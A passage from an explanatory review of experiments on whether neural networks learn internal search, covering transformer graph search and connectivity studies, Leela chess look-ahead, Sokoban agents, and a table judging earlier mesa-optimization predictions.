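| Random graphs, where the lookahead is usually 1 or 2 | Low for larger lookaheads, even some that occurred in training, such as 5 |
| Stars, with chains of points leading out from the start | Reasonable on balanced graphs, worse on random ones |
| Balanced graphs, with lookaheads from 1 to 20 equally common and shortcuts removed | Nearly perfect on all three kinds |

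The researchers then traced the computation in networks that had learned from balanced graphs. For each point, the network keeps a set of other points reachable from it, and each layer merges sets that overlap. If point 3 is in the set for point 1, and point 5 is in the set for point 3, the network adds 5 to the set for 1. Merging can double the distance covered at each layer, so three layers could cover eight steps. The earlier method of joining short maze routes into longer ones is similar, but here training produced the search.

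The network explores every branch at once and doesn't rank the routes it finds. It therefore searches in the same sense as the maze path-finder, which also spreads outward until it reaches the exit. But its method was not fully general. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer, because it had not learned to merge the largest sets available at each layer.

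All three networks trained on hundreds of millions of examples, so a large number of different problems was not enough to produce search. A network could get most random graphs right by looking a step or two ahead, so the differences between them mostly didn't matter. This matches the earlier conclusion from the delegation model that adding mazes that wall-following can solve doesn't increase the effective number of tasks. It also fits Vendrov's exception for mazes without shortcuts.

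Even with balanced training, the share of runs that succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. The researchers trained an eight-layer network from 14 random starting points at each graph size. Making the network larger didn't help. When the network wrote out the steps of the search, three layers were enough for every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. The researchers acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how a transformer can learn to write out a search on graphs that contain loops, following one branch to a dead end and then backing up.

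Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to a direct test of the compression argument, in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They trained networks to identify which pairs of points in a graph are connected by some route. They varied the training graphs and measured how much of the learned network consisted of a general algorithm and how much of a heuristic.

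The general algorithm multiplies a table of links by itself. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever two points are linked, and a 1 for each point with itself. The entry for points i and j in A² is

Σₖ Aᵢₖ Aₖⱼ,

which counts the ways to get from i to j in two steps, where staying put counts as a step. If 1 is linked to 2 and 2 to 3, the entry for 1 and 3 is 0 in A but 1 in A². Higher powers cover longer routes. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can use this method for routes of up to 3^L steps, but no further if its weights aren't negative. Two layers can handle 9 steps and three layers can handle 27.

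The heuristic is to guess that two points are connected if both have many links. It works well on typical random graphs, but fails on a graph made of two separate clusters, where each point is linked to every other point in its cluster. All the points have many links, but no route joins the two clusters.

A standard two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 points got nearly every new random graph completely right. But it failed on almost every graph made of two separate chains of ten points, even though no route in these graphs is longer than 9 steps. The network succeeded on the chains when it was trained without any graphs that had a route longer than 9 steps.

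Training on routes that are too long for the algorithm strengthens the heuristic, because the network can only get them right by guessing "connected". When all the routes in a graph are short enough, the algorithm finds every connection, and the heuristic only adds mistakes on points that aren't connected. In a simplified one-layer network, training on such graphs raised the algorithm's share of the weights to nearly 100%, and including a few graphs with longer routes did no harm.

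The training set could also be too narrow. One layer can handle routes of up to 3 steps. When the longest training routes had 2 steps, the network learned to handle routes of that length or shorter but failed on those with 3. When training included routes of 4 steps, it did poorly on all of these. It did best when the longest training routes had 3 steps. Adding layers wouldn't easily fix this. Four layers could in principle handle 81 steps, but a graph with 20 points has no route longer than 19, so training would never require the full method.

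These results add a condition to the compression argument. Variety favours a general procedure when heuristics fail on the new problems but the procedure can still solve them. Problems that the procedure can't solve can favour heuristics instead, however short the procedure would be as a program. However, Ye and colleagues changed the range of difficulty, not the number of distinct graphs, and their algorithm only reports whether a route exists, without choosing one.

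The layout of the graph also matters. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) examines a harder setting, in which the links aren't in the transformer's input, so it has to learn them from separate training examples.

### How the predictions fared

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Playing chess well requires something like internal tree search (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) | Partly right. Leela looks ahead and seems to weigh alternative lines, but no study has found a full tree search in it. |
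| Chess networks rely on heuristics with some aspects of optimization (*Clarifying mesa-optimization*) | Mostly right. Look-ahead depends on the type of position, and heuristics can override it. |
| Maze-solving networks don't apply one procedure repeatedly (*Clarifying mesa-optimization*) | Wrong for small graphs when the training problems are well chosen, but closer to right for ordinary random graphs. |
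| Recurrent networks are more likely to become mesa-optimizers (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) | Supported by the Sokoban agents, though without a controlled comparison between designs. |
| Knapsack networks don't rediscover the standard method (*Clarifying mesa-optimization*) | Still open, since none of these experiments used the knapsack problem. |

The chess result is hard to count for either side because their predictions overlap. Both "something like tree search" and "heuristics with some aspects of optimization" could describe a network that follows two lines of play for a few moves. The 2019 prediction was also about what strong play requires, and finding look-ahead in Leela doesn't show that a network without it would play badly. Disrupting the look-ahead does make Leela fail many difficult puzzles, but researchers chose those puzzles because a weaker network couldn't solve them.

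The Sokoban result best supports those who expected training to produce search. But the network mixes search with heuristics, since its search relies on learned preferences, such as going straight ahead where possible, and resolves conflicts locally. Hobbhahn and Peigné excluded more recurrent designs from their argument, so the result is only weak evidence against it.

A more direct test would be to train identical Sokoban agents on 10, 1,000 and 100,000 levels, with the same number of moves and mix of difficulty, and then look for the path-extending weights in each. If the compression argument is right, agents trained on few levels should store solutions or crude rules, and the planning algorithm should appear once there are enough levels. If the algorithm appeared at the same point in training regardless of the number of levels, practice or the network's design would explain it better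 than variety. None of these Sokoban or chess studies makes that comparison. The graph experiments come closest, and in them the choice of problems mattered more than their number.
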